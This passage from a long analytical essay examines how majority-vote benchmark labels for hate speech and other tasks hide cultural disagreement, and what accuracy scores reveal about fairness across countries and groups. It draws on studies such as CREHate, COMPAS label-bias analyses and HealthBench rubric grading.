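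Even a figure of 5% means that most of the variation is between people in the same zone. Suppose two zones of equal size account for 5% of the variance in strictness, and strictness follows a bell curve in each. A random person from the stricter zone will then be stricter than a random person from the other about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the zones did not differ.

NLPositionality could hardly have shown an effect, because 97% of its annotators belonged to one zone. DIVE's result is harder to interpret. Its annotators all lived in Britain or the United States but were born in about 50 countries. Including zone improved the regression's fit, but not once the researchers also included age, gender and ethnicity. Ethnicity and country of birth often go together, so the regression may have been unable to separate their effects.

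### What this does to CREHate's claim

CREHate is the other dataset in which zone alone didn't improve the fit (p = 0.203). Lee and colleagues had reported strong evidence of differences between countries in the same data, so the discrepancy between the two analyses needs explaining.

The mixed-group comparison had no term for individual annotators, who labelled about 40 posts each on average. In the real country panels, a strict annotator's votes all counted towards one country, but the random draw scattered them across both groups. Some of the gap between countries and mixed groups may therefore come from the particular people who took part, and another 200 or so people from the same country might have labelled differently.

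The zones also matched these five countries poorly. Saakyan and colleagues' test results imply that the analysis added only one parameter for zones, so the countries fell into just two groups. Australia, Britain and the United States fill at least one of these, so Singapore and South Africa can't each have had their own, although they disagreed with each other more than any other pair did. Grouping countries instead by whether they scored high or low on the survey's two main dimensions separated Singapore from South Africa, improved the fit (p = 0.002) and reduced the variance between annotators by 2.3%. Zones also improved the fit once the regression included age, gender and ethnicity (p = 0.008). This is plausible because the South African annotators were much younger than the others, and a difference in age can hide a difference between countries.

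The regression also measures a narrower kind of difference than Lee and colleagues did, because its zone term records only whether people in a zone are stricter overall. For example, country A might object to jokes about religion but accept swearing, while country B does the reverse. If there are equal numbers of each kind of post, the countries are equally strict on average and the zone term is zero, even though they disagree about every post. Measuring agreement between the countries' labels would reveal the difference. Saakyan and colleagues use a separate score to look for individual items like these.

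CREHate therefore supports a weaker version of its central claim. Annotators from its five countries probably do judge hate speech differently, and the evidence is best for Singapore and South Africa. But although all five groups agreed on only 56.2% of posts, much of the disagreement on the other 43.8% would also appear between panels that weren't divided by nationality.

### How much a person's group predicts

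Several studies find that demographic traits predict labels poorly. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), Alipour, Sen and colleagues combined 219,359 annotations from five datasets. They had two AI models from that year label the same texts, then used a regression to predict when a model would agree with a given annotator. They scored the regression with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when the predictors don't help and higher when they are more useful.

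A model with only gender, ethnicity and the text's source dataset as predictors had a pseudo-R² of 0.015. This rose to 0.213 when the researchers added how much annotators disagreed about the text, how strict the annotator was compared with others, how close the annotator was to the average of their own gender and ethnic group, and the label they gave. Many apparent biases towards one group disappeared or reversed from one dataset to another, so a study of a single dataset could easily have reported one of them as a general finding.

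This is good evidence against treating gender or ethnicity as the main reason for disagreement, but it has limited relevance to culture. Alipour and colleagues predicted whether an AI model's label matched a person's, not whether two groups of people agreed with each other, and they didn't include country among the traits. They also measured a text's difficulty by how much its labels varied. Labels vary when men and women disagree about a text, so the regression can attribute an effect to difficulty when it comes partly from a difference between groups. In all five datasets, the AI models' labels matched white annotators' labels more closely than Black annotators' labels, so one group can be consistently worse off even when traits explain very little of the variation.

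Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared groups with individuals more directly in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a particular person would rate a text. Their data contained 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people on five subjects, including offensiveness and politeness. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received either the person's age, gender, race and education, or a number identifying the person, or both.

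For people whose other ratings were in the training data, the traits improved the predictions a little and the identifying number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. For people with no ratings in the training data, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone. If the model had learned how older women, for example, tend to rate offensiveness, its predictions for new older women should have improved too.

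Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the small improvement was concentrated among people with a combination of traits that nobody else in the test data shared. A description such as "a Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree" could then identify a single person, and the model had apparently used it to reproduce that person's labelling habits. There was no consistent improvement for people with common combinations.

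All the annotators in this experiment lived in the United States, so it did not directly test differences between countries. The result also does not hold in every experiment. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss an earlier one by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) in which adding traits improved predictions, while adding identifying numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone.

Country is a variable in one of the four collections of harmful language that Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed in *Who and What?*. They used multilevel regression to test thousands of possible effects, including combinations of annotators' traits with features of the text. In two of the collections, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself once the regression allowed for individual annotators and items. An earlier analysis of one of these two had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues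 suggest this was because it lacked a term for individual annotators.

The annotators in Davani and colleagues' data were divided at random into two halves, and each half was analysed separately. How much annotators valued care was the only trait that had a clear effect on the labels by itself in both halves. Country mattered mainly in combination with another trait, such as age among Egyptians or socio-economic status among Chinese annotators. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves, though the people were similar and the comments were the same. An effect found in one sample of Egyptians may therefore not hold for another.

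Saakyan and colleagues found clear differences between cultural zones in the same data, but the two findings could both be correct because the studies used different tests. Maurer and colleagues tested so many effects that they used a method which pushes small or uncertain ones towards zero. Saakyan and colleagues tested only whether the zones together improved the fit. Small national differences can together improve the fit even if no single country's difference is large or certain enough to show up under the stricter method.

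### Similar people, opposite labels

The evidence supports the view that labels differ on average between cultures. Countries agreed with each other less often than mixed groups did in two datasets, regions differed in their average ratings in a third, and accounting for cultural zones improved the statistical fit in most of the datasets that could be tested. Labels appear to vary much more within each culture, because individual habits and values explain far more of the variation than any trait researchers have recorded.

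These findings fit together because a majority vote can turn a small difference into a complete disagreement. Suppose 55% of people in country A find a post offensive and 45% of people in country B do. If everybody voted, the majority label would be "offensive" in A and "fine" in B. Yet two random people would agree about the post 50.5% of the time if both came from A, and 49.5% of the time if one came from each country. The two countries would get opposite labels even though nationality barely predicts how a person will judge the post.

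A difference between two groups' labels is thus a poor guide to what any one member thinks. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cautions against the *ecological fallacy*, the mistake of assuming that a person shares the average view of their group. A benchmark's makers commit it when they hire one Singaporean and treat that person's answers as Singapore's. Even five people from each country may be too few for a post on which opinion is closely divided. The two annotators from country B who disliked the mother-in-law joke may or may not share the view of most people in their country.

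## What accuracy on one labelling shows about fairness

When people in country B would label many posts differently from the reference, how often a model agrees with them depends partly on its accuracy against the reference labels and partly on which posts it gets wrong by those labels. If there are only two possible labels, such as "fine" and "offensive", the relation can be calculated exactly.

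### From one score to another

Let e be the share of posts on which the model's label differs from the reference label, d the share on which country B's majority label differs from it, and x the share on which both differ. Each post falls into one of four cases: only the model's label differs from the reference, only country B's does, both do, or neither does.

| | Country B agrees with the reference | Country B differs from the reference |
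|---|---|---|
| Model gives the reference label | Model matches both: 1 − e − d + x | Model matches only the reference: d − x |
| Model gives the other label | Model matches neither: e − x | Model matches only country B: x |

In the bottom right cell the model must match country B, because there are only two labels and both have rejected the same one. By country B's labels, the model is wrong in the top right and bottom left cells:

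group error = (d − x) + (e − x) = e + d − 2x

Suppose that reference accuracy is 90%, so the error rate e is 10%, and that the group disagrees with the reference labels on 26% of posts (d), which is how often Singapore and South Africa disagreed in CREHate. The overlap x, the share of all posts that are both disputed and model errors, can't be larger than e, so it lies between 0% and 10%. Group accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 64% to 84%. If none of the model's errors fall on disputed posts, the group error is 36% and group accuracy is 64%. If all of them do, the group error is 16% and group accuracy is 84%.

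If errors were equally common on disputed and undisputed posts, x would be 2.6% and group accuracy about 69%. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, models' errors on Arabic comments were concentrated on those that had split the annotators, which suggests a larger overlap. But three annotators can disagree about a comment that two countries would label the same way, so that study can't give a value for x.

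A model that matches the reference perfectly has a group accuracy of exactly 74% for country B. Raising reference accuracy from 90% to 100% could therefore raise country B's figure from 64% to 74% or lower it from 84% to 74%. Correcting an error on an undisputed post improves accuracy by both standards, but correcting one on a disputed post replaces country B's answer with the reference answer.

A model's accuracy is d − 2x lower against country B's labels than against the reference labels, where d is the share of posts on which the two sets of labels disagree and x is the share on which the model sides with country B over the reference. Since x can't exceed e, the model's error rate against the reference, the gap is at least d − 2e. With d at 26%, a model with 90% reference accuracy must score at least 6 points lower on country B's labels. At 95% the gap is at least 16 points, and at 100%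 it is 26. When disagreement is common, very high reference accuracy is evidence that a model agrees with the reference more than with country B, because the model must side with the reference on most disputed posts to achieve it.

With three or more labels, the model's label and country B's label can both differ from the reference label and from each other, so a post in the bottom right cell may not be a match. This can lower group accuracy, but in this example it still falls between 64% and 84%.

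### What one answer per post allows

The same reasoning limits how well a model can do by two standards at once. When South Africa and Singapore agree about a post, one answer can match both. When they disagree, a yes-or-no answer matches exactly one. The two group accuracies therefore can't add up to more than

2(1 − d) + d = 2 − d

When d is 26%, meaning the two sets of labels disagree on 26% of posts, a model's accuracies against the two sets can add up to at most 174%. A model that always gave South Africa's label would score 100% against South Africa's labels and 74% against the other set. The highest equal scores are 87% each, which require the model to give the agreed label on every undisputed post and match each set on half of the disputed posts.

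Culture doesn't account for all of the missing 13 points. CREHate's mixed-nationality panels also disagreed with each other on about 19% of posts, so a model that scored equally well against two of those panels could reach at most 90.5% against both.

The limit also holds only if the model gives everyone the same answer. A model that identified which country's standard to apply, and applied it accurately, could in principle score 100% against both countries' labels.

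### A leaderboard that picks the wrong model

Imagine that the company has to choose between two models, P and Q.

| | Accuracy by the reference | Accuracy by country B's labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 90% | 70% | 160% |
| Model Q | 85% | 80% | 165% |

A leaderboard that uses only the reference ranks P first. If the company treats the reference as country A's standard and weights the two figures by the share of its users in each country, Q ranks above P when more than a third of users are in country B.

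Q is also arguably the more competent model. Each disputed post adds one match to a model's total, whichever label the model gives it. Each undisputed post, where the reference and country B agree, adds two matches if the model is right and none if it is wrong. The difference between P's total of 160% and Q's 165% must therefore come from undisputed posts. Q was right on more of them, by 2.5% of all posts. The leaderboard ranks P higher only because P matched the reference more often on disputed posts, even though P made more errors where the two labellings agree.

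### GPT-4 and the labels of five countries

Lee and colleagues compared five language models' answers with the labels that CREHate's annotators gave in each country. Each model received a definition of hate speech and a post, and chose between "hate" and "non-hate". The researchers asked the question in five wordings, each with the two options in both orders, and averaged the ten results. A November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 matched the labels best. All five models are now old, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

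| Model | United States | Britain | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6% | 79.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.6% | 72.5% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| OPT | 69.3% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 66.9% | 64.1% |
| Orca 2 | 69.1% | 70.0% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 68.6% |
| Flan-T5 | 67.5% | 68.6% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 68.2% |

GPT-4 matched American labels most often and Singaporean labels least often, with a gap of 6.0 points. For the 980 largely American posts from SBIC, the paper reports a gap of 6.79 points, with GPT-4 scoring 82.1% and 75.3%. People often mistakenly quote the 6.79-point gap as the overall result.

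Adding a model's accuracies for two countries helps separate disagreement between the countries from plain error. South Africa and Singapore agreed on 74% of posts, so the two accuracies can total at most 174%. GPT-4's total was 152.7%, which means that it matched the shared label on 63.3% of all posts and contradicted both countries on 10.7%, or about one in seven of the posts they agreed on. On the disputed posts, it matched South Africa's label 57% of the time and Singapore's 43%. The resulting accuracy gap of 3.4 points was much smaller than the 10.7 points lost for both countries.

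Singapore's labels may have been harder to predict. Its annotators agreed with each other less than those of any other country, and a label decided by a three-to-two vote is hard to predict. Lee and colleagues therefore looked only at posts on which all five of a country's annotators agreed. GPT-4 matched 95.3% of these labels for the United States and 87.1% for Singapore, so the gap grew to 8.1 points.

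Lee and colleagues conclude that the bias is inherent to the model and does not reflect annotation quality. The result suggests that close votes didn't cause the whole gap, but differences in the posts or the annotators could still explain it. Each country had its own set of unanimous posts, and Singapore's may have been harder. The American annotators all held Mechanical Turk's "Masters" status, which marks highly experienced workers, while the Singaporeans came from a different website. The significance test compared results across the ten versions of the question, so it shows that the gap didn't depend on the wording, but not that another hundred Singaporeans would have produced the same gap.

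Not every model favoured the American labels. GPT-3.5 did slightly better on Singapore's labels than on American ones. On the 600 posts Lee and colleagues gathered from outside the United States, Flan-T5 matched Singapore's labels most often (64.6%) and American labels least often (58.7%).

The ranking problem also appears in the table. OPT beats Flan-T5 by 1.8 points and ranks third of the five models by American labels, but it trails Flan-T5 by 4.0 points and ranks last by Singapore's. GPT-4 ranks first by every country's labels, so a company that could afford it would have chosen it whichever labels it used.

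Lee and colleagues then tried to get around the limit of one answer per post by telling GPT-4 which country to consider, for example by asking whether a post was hateful "in Singapore". This changed between 6.5% and 8% of its answers but didn't bring them closer to the named country's labels. Accuracy on Singapore's labels was 73.3% with Singapore named in the question and 74.7% with no country named. Accuracy didn't improve for any of the other four countries either.

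Training models to predict each country's labels worked better than asking them to. The researchers trained several smaller language models on labels from all five countries, with a marker for the country in front of each post. One of them, Twitter-RoBERTa, had an F1 score of 73.5 on Singapore's labels, compared with 67.5 for a version trained on Singapore's labels alone. Some of this gain may come from extra data, since the model with markers was trained on five times as many labels.

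A newer model might predict Singaporean opinion far better than GPT-4 did, and might make use of a country's name. But if it gives everyone the same answer, its accuracies for South Africa and Singapore on these posts still can't add up to more than 174%.

### Equal accuracy by a biased standard

The company might reply that it promised only to judge posts from both countries equally well by one published policy, not to match each country's own labels. That promise is reasonable, but the company's equal accuracy for both countries is weak evidence that it kept that promise if the people who labelled the posts under that policy made more mistakes about one country's posts.

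A benchmark might contain 1,000 posts by writers in each of two countries, A and B, where the policy clearly permits 900 posts from each country and forbids the other 100. The annotators label country A's posts correctly, but they misread country B's dialect and mark 90 of its permitted posts as offensive. A model that reproduces every label is 100% accurate against the labels for both countries, but it removes a tenth of country B's permitted posts and none of country A's.

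A model that applied the policy perfectly would look worse, scoring 100% for country A but only 91% for country B, because it would disagree with the 90 wrong labels. An auditor might then report a bias against country B and ask the company to fix it.

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) analyses this problem mathematically for models that have equal error rates across two groups when tested on labels that contain mistakes. If the mistakes are equally common in both groups, the model is also equally likely to detect offensive posts in both groups when judged by the correct labels. If the mistakes are more common in one group, the model can have equal error rates on the labels it was tested on but unequal rates on the correct ones, so it wrongly appears fair.

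In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) describe accuracy as a measure of "label alignment". Their example is redlining, in which American lenders refused loans to qualified Black applicants. If old records mark these applicants as likely defaulters, a model that refuses similar people will count as accurate. It may also pass the equality of opportunity test, which compares how often reliable borrowers in each group are refused. The test uses the same records to identify reliable borrowers, so it doesn't count the people lenders wrongly rejected as reliable.

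### The older debate about tests

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1960s, when American civil rights law made it urgent to know whether admission and employment tests discriminated against Black applicants. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate that followed. Researchers compared test scores with a *criterion*, a later measure of success such as college grades, much as an AI model's outputs are compared with reference labels.

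T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the company behind the SAT admission test, called a test biased if it consistently predicted grades that were too high or too low for members of a group. She compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they received. If those grades were fair, the test favoured these students. But the grades may have been biased against them, and Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT may be biased but less so than the grades.

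Robert Thorndike acknowledged in 1971 that the discussion had assumed a criterion that was "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model*, from the same debate, points out that a biased criterion can make a fair test seem unfair.

Also in 1971, Richard Darlington expressed four definitions of a culturally fair test in the same mathematical form. Each states how strongly test scores may correlate with membership of a cultural group. Here A is group membership, R is the test score, Y is the criterion (in this case, grades), and ρ is a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. The table uses an assumed value of 0.2 for ρ(A,Y), the correlation between group membership and grades.

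| What counts as fair | Permitted ρ(A,R) | If the test predicts grades moderately, ρ(R,Y) = 0.5 | If it predicts them perfectly, ρ(R,Y) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same score predicts the same grade in every group (Cleary) | ρ(A,Y) ÷ ρ(R,Y) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Groups pass the test in proportion to how many would succeed (Thorndike) | ρ(A,Y) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| People with the same grades get the same scores on average, whatever their group | ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
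| Scores don't differ between groups | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For an imperfect test, the four definitions each give a different answer. For a perfect test, the three that use grades all permit a correlation of 0.2, the correlation already present in the grades. A test that reproduced the grades exactly would pass all three, even if prejudiced teachers had given those grades. The fourth definition avoids this problem because it doesn't use grades, but a test that accurately recorded the effects of unequal schooling would fail it.

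Darlington proposed asking whether a test was "culturally optimal" instead of whether it was "culturally fair". As Cole explains in *Bias in Selection*, a college first decides how much it values admitting members of a minority, and expresses this as k points on the criterion, here grades. It then treats a minority applicant with a predicted grade of Y as equal to a majority applicant with Y + k. No data can determine k. If k is zero, the college admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades.

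Cole shows how much the choice of selection rule affects the number of minority applicants admitted. In one of her examples, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The test predicts success equally well in both groups, but minority applicants score lower on average. Selecting the applicants with the highest predicted grades admits 4.5% of the minority applicants. Thorndike's rule admits 13.3%. Cole's own rule, which gives everyone who would succeed the same chance of a place, admits 16.4%, and Darlington's, with k set to half a point, admits 20%.

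These rules reflect different ideas of fairness, and a college could defend any of them. But all of them use grades as the record of who succeeds, so none would reveal that the grades were unfair. Choosing a rule is a separate task from checking the grades, just as choosing a fairness measure for an AI model is separate from checking its labels.

Grazioso and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, but that neither the Act nor the EU's data protection regulation specifies how to measure bias. European law leaves that choice to providers, to technical standards and ultimately to the interpretation of discrimination law.

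### How much label bias it takes

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated how much label bias would overturn a finding of fairness. They studied scores that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can observe every crime, so researchers check the scores against rearrests, which are an especially doubtful substitute for drug offences. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

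The researchers reanalysed data on COMPAS, a commercial score. To simplify the mathematics, they assumed that the records for Black defendants were complete and that some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. They asked how the score's apparent fairness would change as the number of uncaught reoffenders grew.

One measure of the COMPAS score's quality is the chance that a random reoffender scores higher than a random person who didn't reoffend. It was about 0.69 for both groups, where 0.5 would be guesswork, so COMPAS seemed to work equally well for both. But if 5% of the white defendants had reoffended without being detected, the true figure for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% had, which is enough to make the two groups' reoffending rates equal, it could be from 0.51 to 0.84.

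COMPAS also passed a test of calibration, which checks whether defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Twenty hidden reoffenders would be enough to make it fail if they all had a score of 8 out of 10. If at most a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden, it would still take only 30.

Label bias can also make a fair score look unfair. In sentencing records from Pennsylvania, a score the researchers built seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk of reoffending. But the score could have been well calibrated if 6.9% of the white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

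These are worst cases, and their ranges are wide because they assume that hidden reoffenders are exactly where they would change the result most. Fogliato and colleagues accept that such extremes may be unlikely, but the arrest records alone can't rule them out. The range of 64% to 84% for country B's accuracy has the same weakness, since it allows for all of a model's errors falling on disputed posts, or none.

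Rearrest labels are only partly comparable to labels that reflect cultural disagreement. A rearrest label can be wrong because someone either committed another crime or didn't, even if nobody knows which. The labels on the 90 mislabelled posts from country B were also wrong, because a clear policy permitted those posts. But when people in two countries disagree about whether a joke is insulting, there may be no correct label.

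### A gap that disappeared

An audit of speech recognition in India produced a gap that came from the labels, not the systems. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, had planned to repeat an American study in which five companies' systems had error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. They recorded English conversations with 112 school and college students from rural and urban areas, all of whom spoke English as a second language, and then tested systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

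The reference labels in such a test are transcripts written by people. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words in the human transcript

Freelance transcribers with backgrounds similar to the people Indian AI firms hire wrote the first version of the transcripts. The researchers then checked it against the recordings and restored the speaker's wording where a transcriber had corrected the grammar or shortened a sentence. In a last round, they added missing fillers such as "umm" and words that speakers had left unfinished.

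The systems appeared to be much worse at transcribing rural students when scored against the first transcripts, but the difference disappeared when they were scored against the final ones. Rural students made more grammatical mistakes, and the transcribers, who lived in cities, had corrected these mistakes in the first transcripts despite instructions not to. The systems had transcribed what the students said, so correct output was counted as errors.

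Suppose a student says "I am going to the market for buy vegetable", and the transcriber writes "I am going to the market to buy vegetables". A machine that records every word as spoken is marked wrong on two of the nine words, an error rate of 22%. A student who speaks textbook English gives the transcriber nothing to correct, so the same machine gets a perfect score.

The study is small, and the researchers corrected the transcripts themselves, apparently without hiding which speakers were rural. It does not undermine the American result, which came from different recordings and transcripts. But anyone can check a transcript by listening to the recording, so the study is stronger evidence of label bias than a disagreement about offensiveness could be. It also shows that unequal accuracy is no more conclusive than equal accuracy until someone has checked the labels.

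Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) write in *Fairness On The Ground* that fairness researchers commonly admit their labels might be biased but rarely measure that bias. Checking can take a lot of work, as it did in India, where the team had to go through every transcript twice.

### What a high score does establish

Accuracy against a benchmark's labels measures how well a model meets the standard those labels set. If annotators applied a clear policy carefully, a model with 95% accuracy also applies that policy well, at least to posts like those in the benchmark. This matters for fairness because a company that publishes a fair policy but enforces it badly also treats people unfairly.

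Bakalar and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, separate three questions that are easy to confuse when looking at a single score. The first is whether a product's aims are fair to the people it affects, the second is whether the written policy takes account of different groups' experiences, and the third is whether the annotators and models carry out the policy equally well for everyone. Accuracy against the reference helps answer only the third. If a model passes and people in country B still object, the company should look at its policy or product, because retraining the model on the same labels won't help.

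If a model gets a fraction e of the reference labels wrong and another group disagrees with a fraction d of them, the model's error by that group's standard can't exceed e + d. For example, if country B disagrees with 3% of the reference labels and the model misses 4%, the model matches country B on at least 93% of posts. For most factual items, d should be close to zero once careful people have checked the answers, so a high score carries over across countries. If nobody has measured d, the score alone guarantees nothing about country B.

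To measure d, the team has people in country B label a random sample of the benchmark's items and counts how often their majority label differs from the reference. This requires no model, so the result applies to every model later tested on the benchmark. If the team also keeps country B's label for each item, it can count a model's matches with those labels on the sample directly and doesn't need the range.

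The sample has to be large enough to give a reliable figure. If country B's labels differ from the reference labels on 26% of 200 posts, the figure for the whole benchmark could plausibly be from 20% to 32%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) warns that auditors often compare single percentages for small groups and mistake chance differences for bias. It recommends a statistical test that accounts for each group's size and shows when there is too little data to reach a conclusion.

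An average can also hide a topic on which the groups often disagree. A model could score 100% against the American labels in Bui and colleagues' collection of memes and still contradict the Chinese majority on 58% of the memes about transgender people.

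## How scoring against one labelling rewards agreement with the majority

A benchmark can favour one group's views without anyone intending it. Majority voting, accuracy scoring and keeping the best-scoring model each favour the more common view, and their effects can add up.

### The vote

Suppose that 70% of the people who might label a post belong to group A and 30% to group B. In group A, 80% call the post fine, but in group B only 10% do. The share of the whole pool that calls it fine is:

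0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

With 59% in favour, the majority label is "fine", although nine in ten members of group B object. If the groups were the same size, the share in favour would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%, and the label would be "offensive", even though nobody's opinion had changed. The label flips when group A's share of the pool falls below about 57%.

Five annotators drawn at random from the first pool would choose "fine" about 67% of the time, and five from the evenly divided pool about 41% of the time. The make-up of the pool changes only the odds for a single post, but over thousands of posts it consistently skews the labels in one direction.

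Group B still has some influence. If all its members objected to a post, "offensive" would be the majority label whenever fewer than about 71% of group A called the post fine. A minority can therefore decide the label only when the larger group is divided, which excludes the posts on which the two groups differ most. Screening methods that remove annotators for disagreeing with the rest can shrink group B's share further.

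Wallace, Cai and colleagues propose an alternative to majority voting. They call majority voting the most popular way to combine labels and say it is optimal when annotators are unbiased domain experts. If experts are all trying to identify the same bird, their separate mistakes tend to cancel out. But group B's objections to the post express a real disagreement with group A, so outvoting them doesn't remove an error.

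### The score

A match with the reference label earns one point. If pₖ is the probability that the reference label for a post is k, the expected score for answering k is:

1 × pₖ + 0 × (1 − pₖ) = pₖ

The best strategy over a whole benchmark is to give the most likely label for every item. With two labels and an odd number of voters, that label matches the more common view in the pool, because the side with more supporters is more likely to win the vote.

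A model can't improve its score by dividing its answers between the two views. To keep the arithmetic simple, let one randomly chosen annotator supply the reference label, so that it is "fine" with probability 0.59. A model that answers "fine" with probability q can expect to score:

0.59q + 0.41(1 − q) = 0.41 + 0.18q

Expected accuracy is highest, at 59%, when q is 1 and the model always answers "fine". A model that matched the pool's proportions by answering "fine" 59% of the time would score about 52%.

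The formula doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Even if group B found the post deeply insulting and group A hardly cared, answering "offensive" would score no higher. Knowing who is asking doesn't improve the model's score either, because a model that answers "offensive" to users from group B loses a point whenever the reference label is "fine". A benchmark that kept the whole distribution of people's answers as a soft label could score the model differently.

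Accuracy can also reward a model for giving the most common label in the whole dataset, whatever the item. In *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2025) had ten models, all released by May 2024, rate harmful text in 28 languages. Llama Guard, a model built to classify unsafe content, matched the human labels on toxic prompts more often than the other language models, but it ranked almost last on a chance-corrected measure of agreement. The researchers note that a "lazy learner" can get a high percentage by guessing one label.

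### The choice of a model

Developers train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. For example, 20 versions might do equally well on posts where groups A and B agree, and match the reference labels on an average of 50% of disputed posts, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The best of the 20 would typically match the reference labels on about 57% of disputed posts. If the next 20 versions started from that one and varied by the same amount, the best of them would reach about 65%.

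The developers in this example favoured group A without choosing to, by twice picking the version with the highest score. Real versions also differ in how well they handle undisputed posts, which are usually more numerous, so selection may depend mostly on general competence. How strongly selection favours the majority in practice has to be measured.

### Scoring a model against individual people

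In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how much disagreement majority labels leave out. They calculated how often a classifier's decision would match an individual's opinion, instead of how often it matched the majority label.

People also make slips and change their minds, so counting every differing label as a real disagreement would exaggerate the problem. The researchers therefore tried to estimate each person's *primary label*, the one that person would give most often if asked many times. Some datasets show the same item to the same person twice. If f is the chance that an answer differs from the person's usual one, two answers will differ when exactly one of them is a slip. With two possible labels, the rate of changed answers, r, is therefore:

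r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2

In a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, people changed their answer 29.1% of the time on comments that had split annotators roughly 60 to 40. That makes f 17.6%. If a share s of annotators chose a label, the estimated share for whom it is the primary label is:

(s − f) ÷ (1 − 2f)

A 60–40 split becomes about 65–35 after this correction. Where a dataset had no repeated questions, the researchers estimated the slips from patterns in people's answers. They then drew about ten corrected opinions for each item and scored the classifier's single answer against each one.

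The main test used an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label. It gets a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark, so any points it loses on the new test come from disagreement between people.

| Task | Score on majority labels | Score on individuals' primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1.0 (ROC AUC) | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | 100% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 100% | 79.5% |
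| Objects in photographs | 100% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | 100% | 99.7% |

ROC AUC, which Fogliato and colleagues used for COMPAS, is here the chance that a random toxic comment ranks above a random harmless one. The ROC AUC of a real classifier, built to a popular design from a public competition, fell from 0.973 to 0.726 on the same comments. That classifier is now only of historical interest, but the limit on the imaginary classifier still applies to any model that gives one answer per comment.

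In the toxicity data, the majority agreed with only 49.4% of individual judgments that a comment was toxic. In the other cases, the person who objected was outvoted.

The exact scores are less certain than the table suggests. When Gordon and colleagues used their other method to estimate slips on the toxic comments, the score rose from 0.734 to 0.806. The credibility figure comes from 26 people judging 50 articles. The researchers also checked their method on 2,662 cases in which someone had rated the same comment at least three times. Their correction closed 27.4% of the gap between the imaginary classifier's accuracy and the figure based on people's usual answers.

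Under the new score, as Gordon and colleagues point out, a model still does best on any item by giving the majority label. For the post that groups A and B disagree about, "fine" would score 59% instead of 100%, but "offensive" would score only 41%. The score also averages over individuals without separating them by group, so you couldn't tell from it that 80% of group A agree with "fine" but only 10% of group B do.

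### Written answers and the people who set the criteria

Chatbots mostly write paragraphs, which a benchmark can't compare with a single label. The benchmark's makers may instead write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question, and have another AI model check whether an answer meets them. Even if no one votes on the criteria, an answer earns points only for what the rubric's writers thought to include.

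OpenAI's HealthBench works this way. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and physicians wrote the grading criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, Manvi S and colleagues (2025) used it to test Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. They found 637 HealthBench questions about sexual and reproductive health and kept the 330 that consisted of a single message. Myna Bolo answered 244 of them, and HealthBench's automatic grader gave these answers consistently low scores. Two of the researchers, both native Hindi speakers with training in public or reproductive health, then examined the answers to find out why.

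One user asked the chatbot Myna Bolo, "Can I breastfeed in public what are the laws?" It replied that India has no specific law against it and suggested a shawl or dupatta for privacy. The answer lost points because it didn't mention that American law protects breastfeeding in public, as one criterion required. When another user asked what an intrauterine device costs, the chatbot replied that Indian government hospitals fit them for free. The criterion for that answer covered American insurance and prices of up to $1,300 or more.

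The seven published cases are not equally convincing. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she cried every day and couldn't sleep. The chatbot, Myna Bolo, suggested talking to family, warm turmeric milk, meditation and herbal tea, and advised seeing a doctor if the feelings didn't go away. The rubric required examples of prescription drugs, which the chatbot's makers had told it not to recommend. An Indian doctor might also have wanted a more urgent referral. In another case, the grader read "heavy bleed 48" as a woman's age and the chatbot read it as 48 hours. That disagreement came from an ambiguous question and had little to do with culture.

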